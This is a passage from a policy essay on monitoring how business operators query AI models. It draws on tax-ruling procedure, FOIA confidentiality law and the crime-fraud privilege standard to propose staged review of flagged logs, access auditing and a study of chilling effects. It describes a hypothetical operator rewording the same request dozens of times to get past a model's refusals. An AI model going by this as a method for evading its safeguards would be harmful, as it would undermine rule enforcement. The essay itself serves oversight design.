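The only way to contest a refusal under this procedure is to forgo the answer. That may suit a company that would rather stay silent than reveal a deal early. The SEC rule suits operator B poorly, because it delays publication without removing trade secrets, and an inhaler can take years to develop. The tax procedure would protect B for longer, because the deletions remain after publication.

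### What carries over to questions for a model

A letter ruling involves one named applicant, one plan and months of work. At the rate used earlier, 20,000 operators would send a model 1.2 million requests in 90 days and expect each answer within seconds. A provider could not give notice and hear objections for every request, but it could do so for the operators that the two-stage test would leave for human review, who would number between ten and a few hundred.

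The lack of sworn facts is a bigger problem. The IRS knows who is asking, and a company officer who lies to it risks prosecution. Operator A can tell a model that its inhaler is a refill without anyone at the company vouching for the description. If A applied to the IRS, it would also have to list its earlier requests, so it could not present its 60th rewording as a new question. An overseer of a model has to reconstruct that history from the log.

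The IRS also prevents some shopping for answers by refusing to rule on alternative plans or hypothetical situations. If it is about to rule against a company, it lets the company withdraw its request, but then normally informs the officials who would examine the company's tax return. Copying these rules would remove much of a model's value to operator B, which uses it to compare doses, devices and trials before choosing one.

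A provider could adopt only the sworn statement. Before a sensitive project, B could register a statement, signed by an officer, that describes the plan and promises to follow the rule. The provider would keep it sealed unless software flagged the project. B would file one form per project instead of one per question. A could file a false statement, but a regulator could later compare that signed account of its plans with its sales.

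### Confidentiality after a regulator gets the records

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires regulators, and others involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These duties have applied since August 2025. They do not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The duties cover work under the AI Act, so if a drug regulator obtained B's questions while enforcing drug law, B would have to rely on that law's confidentiality rules.

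In the US, anyone can request federal agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A competitor could use FOIA to request whatever a private provider has given to an agency, but not logs that only the provider holds. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private in practice and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

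These protections have a gap for operators. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn the "submitter" of confidential business information before releasing it under FOIA. The SEC's procedure, in the eCFR's *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act*, likewise lets the submitter request confidential treatment. If a provider hands over B's questions, the provider is the submitter, and B may never be warned. B's contract should require the provider to request confidential treatment and pass any warning on to B.

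### Opening a flagged record

American courts already have a standard for when a judge may read confidential legal advice. Conversations between a client and a lawyer are normally privileged, but not if the client wanted help to commit a future crime or fraud. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge may read disputed material privately to decide whether this exception applies. The party challenging the privilege must first present facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the material may contain evidence that it does.

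An overseer could use a similar standard, with each step opening a little more:

| Step | Who approves it | What becomes readable | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the remaining text | A fixed rule, at 25 related queries | Nothing | Frozen on day 36 | Frozen on day 36 |
| Compare the questions on sealed hardware | A fixed rule | One result: plan changes, only wording changes, or unclear | "Only wording changes", if the test works | "Plan changes", if it works |
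| Read ten consecutive requests | A person outside the investigating team | Ten requests, without the company's name | The same sale under new labels | Needed only if the test fails. Different doses and devices, so the case closes |
| Read the whole remaining series | An independent lawyer or former judge | The series and the company's name | Opened | Stays closed |
| Get sales records or internal emails | A regulator or court with legal power | Records outside the log | May prove or disprove evasion | Stays closed |

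The person who approves access should not report to the people looking for evaders or to the sales staff who want to keep the customer. Nobody who works for a competitor should see the text, which makes it harder to use industry experts. For B, who reads the requests matters more than how many they read, because a single question about the inhaler reveals the plan.

A finding that only the wording changes from one request to the next justifies human review better than a count of refusals does. The reviewer should read consecutive requests, because a random sample may omit the steps that show whether the plan is changing.

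It is hard to decide when to notify a company that its records will be read, because the overseer cannot tell at the start whether the company is honest, and so cannot warn only the honest ones. If the provider warns a dishonest company before anyone reads its requests, the company can delete internal emails and stop making such requests, although it cannot change the frozen log. But if the provider never gives notice, an honest company cannot explain itself or learn that a stranger has read its plans.

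A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to read the ten requests first. If they clear the operator, the provider closes the case, deletes the reviewer's notes and tells the operator what happened. If they support the suspicion, the provider notifies the operator before opening the rest, unless the approver finds a specific risk that the operator will destroy evidence. Any delay in notifying the operator should have a fixed limit, such as 90 days.

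An operator should then have time to reply before it loses its account or the provider reports it. The IRS's 20 days would be a fair minimum. B could point to requests that the reviewer had not seen, or ask the drug regulator to confirm its licence application. B could also appeal under a pseudonym, as taxpayers can in the Tax Court, so that the people hearing the appeal need not learn which company has the plan.

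Published designs seldom include a way for someone to contest an action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, but a way to contest an action clearly visible in only one. They chose the documents by hand and could not check for unpublished procedures, so these counts reflect what developers describe, which may differ from what they do.

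### Checking that nobody read more than they should

A provider may promise that nobody reads an operator's requests without approval. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that to make such a promise checkable, a company must fix four things in advance: the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would show whether it was followed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it was followed. The paper is about the actions of AI agents, but the method also works for those of human reviewers.

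An auditor can check the promise that reviewers read only approved requests by comparing two records. The approval system records which requests a reviewer may read, and a separate key service, which must decrypt each request before anyone can read it, records what it decrypts. If a reviewer had approval to read ten of operator B's requests but the key service decrypted 20, the reviewer opened ten without permission and the promise was broken. If part of the key service's record is missing, the auditor cannot confirm the promise, even if every surviving entry has a matching approval.

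The approval must name the exact requests, because a general note such as "B approved for review" would cover all 60 requests. The reviewer should have no control over the key service's record. Digital signatures show that nobody has altered its entries, but not that the system recorded every access. The auditor has to check separately for a second, unencrypted copy of the requests.

An operator should be able to get the part of the access record that covers its own confidential records. It would then know how many people had read a confidential plan, for example, which could help in a later trade-secret case.

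### Whether monitoring deters honest questions

The main objection is that honest operators will stop asking questions. If B expects that 60 careful questions will make it look suspicious, it may guess what the rule requires or use a model that keeps no log. The overseer would then see fewer questions in the log, and operators would break the rule by accident more often.

There is some evidence that companies react this way. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule kept banks, health-care providers and law firms from adopting its strongest models. But these companies objected to storage in general, so their reaction does not show how many would stop asking about rules.

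Evidence from compliance advice is mostly indirect. In *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009), the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati argues that taxpayers seldom request advance rulings partly because a request draws the tax authority's attention to them. The parallel is close, but Givati argues from incentives and does not measure the effect. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' conversations with company lawyers, reasoning that weaker protection would discourage companies from getting advice on how to obey the law. The Court did not measure this effect either.

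A better measurement comes from Wikipedia. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This suggests that people avoid lawful reading when they think someone is watching, but companies may behave differently because they have deadlines and legal departments.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a promise to protect good-faith questions would restore the incentive to ask. One model is the privilege in *Upjohn*, which covers what a company told its lawyer but not the underlying facts. A regulator could likewise promise never to treat a question as a violation or as grounds for an inspection, and could still investigate an unlicensed sale. An operator would lose this protection if it lied about its plan or used the answers to break the rule. Without those exceptions,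 A could claim good faith for all 60 rewordings.

This reply addresses the fear of punishment, but B may be more afraid of exposure. Suppose an answer is worth $5,000 to B, leaking B's plan would cost it $10 million, and asking creates a one-in-1,000 chance that the plan leaks through the review process. The expected loss is $10,000, so B would not ask, even with complete immunity from punishment. If better access rules cut the chance to one in 10,000, the expected loss would fall to $1,000 and asking would be worthwhile. Honest operators therefore need both the promise and the access rules.

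A provider could test this by introducing the review rules to randomly chosen groups of operators at different times, announcing them to each group as they take effect. If advisory queries fell in the groups that already had the rules but not in the others, the rules would be the likely cause. Noisy totals would be enough for this comparison, so nobody would have to read the queries. The provider would still need to ask some operators where they now get advice, if anywhere, because companies that have started guessing are a much bigger worry than those that consult a lawyer.
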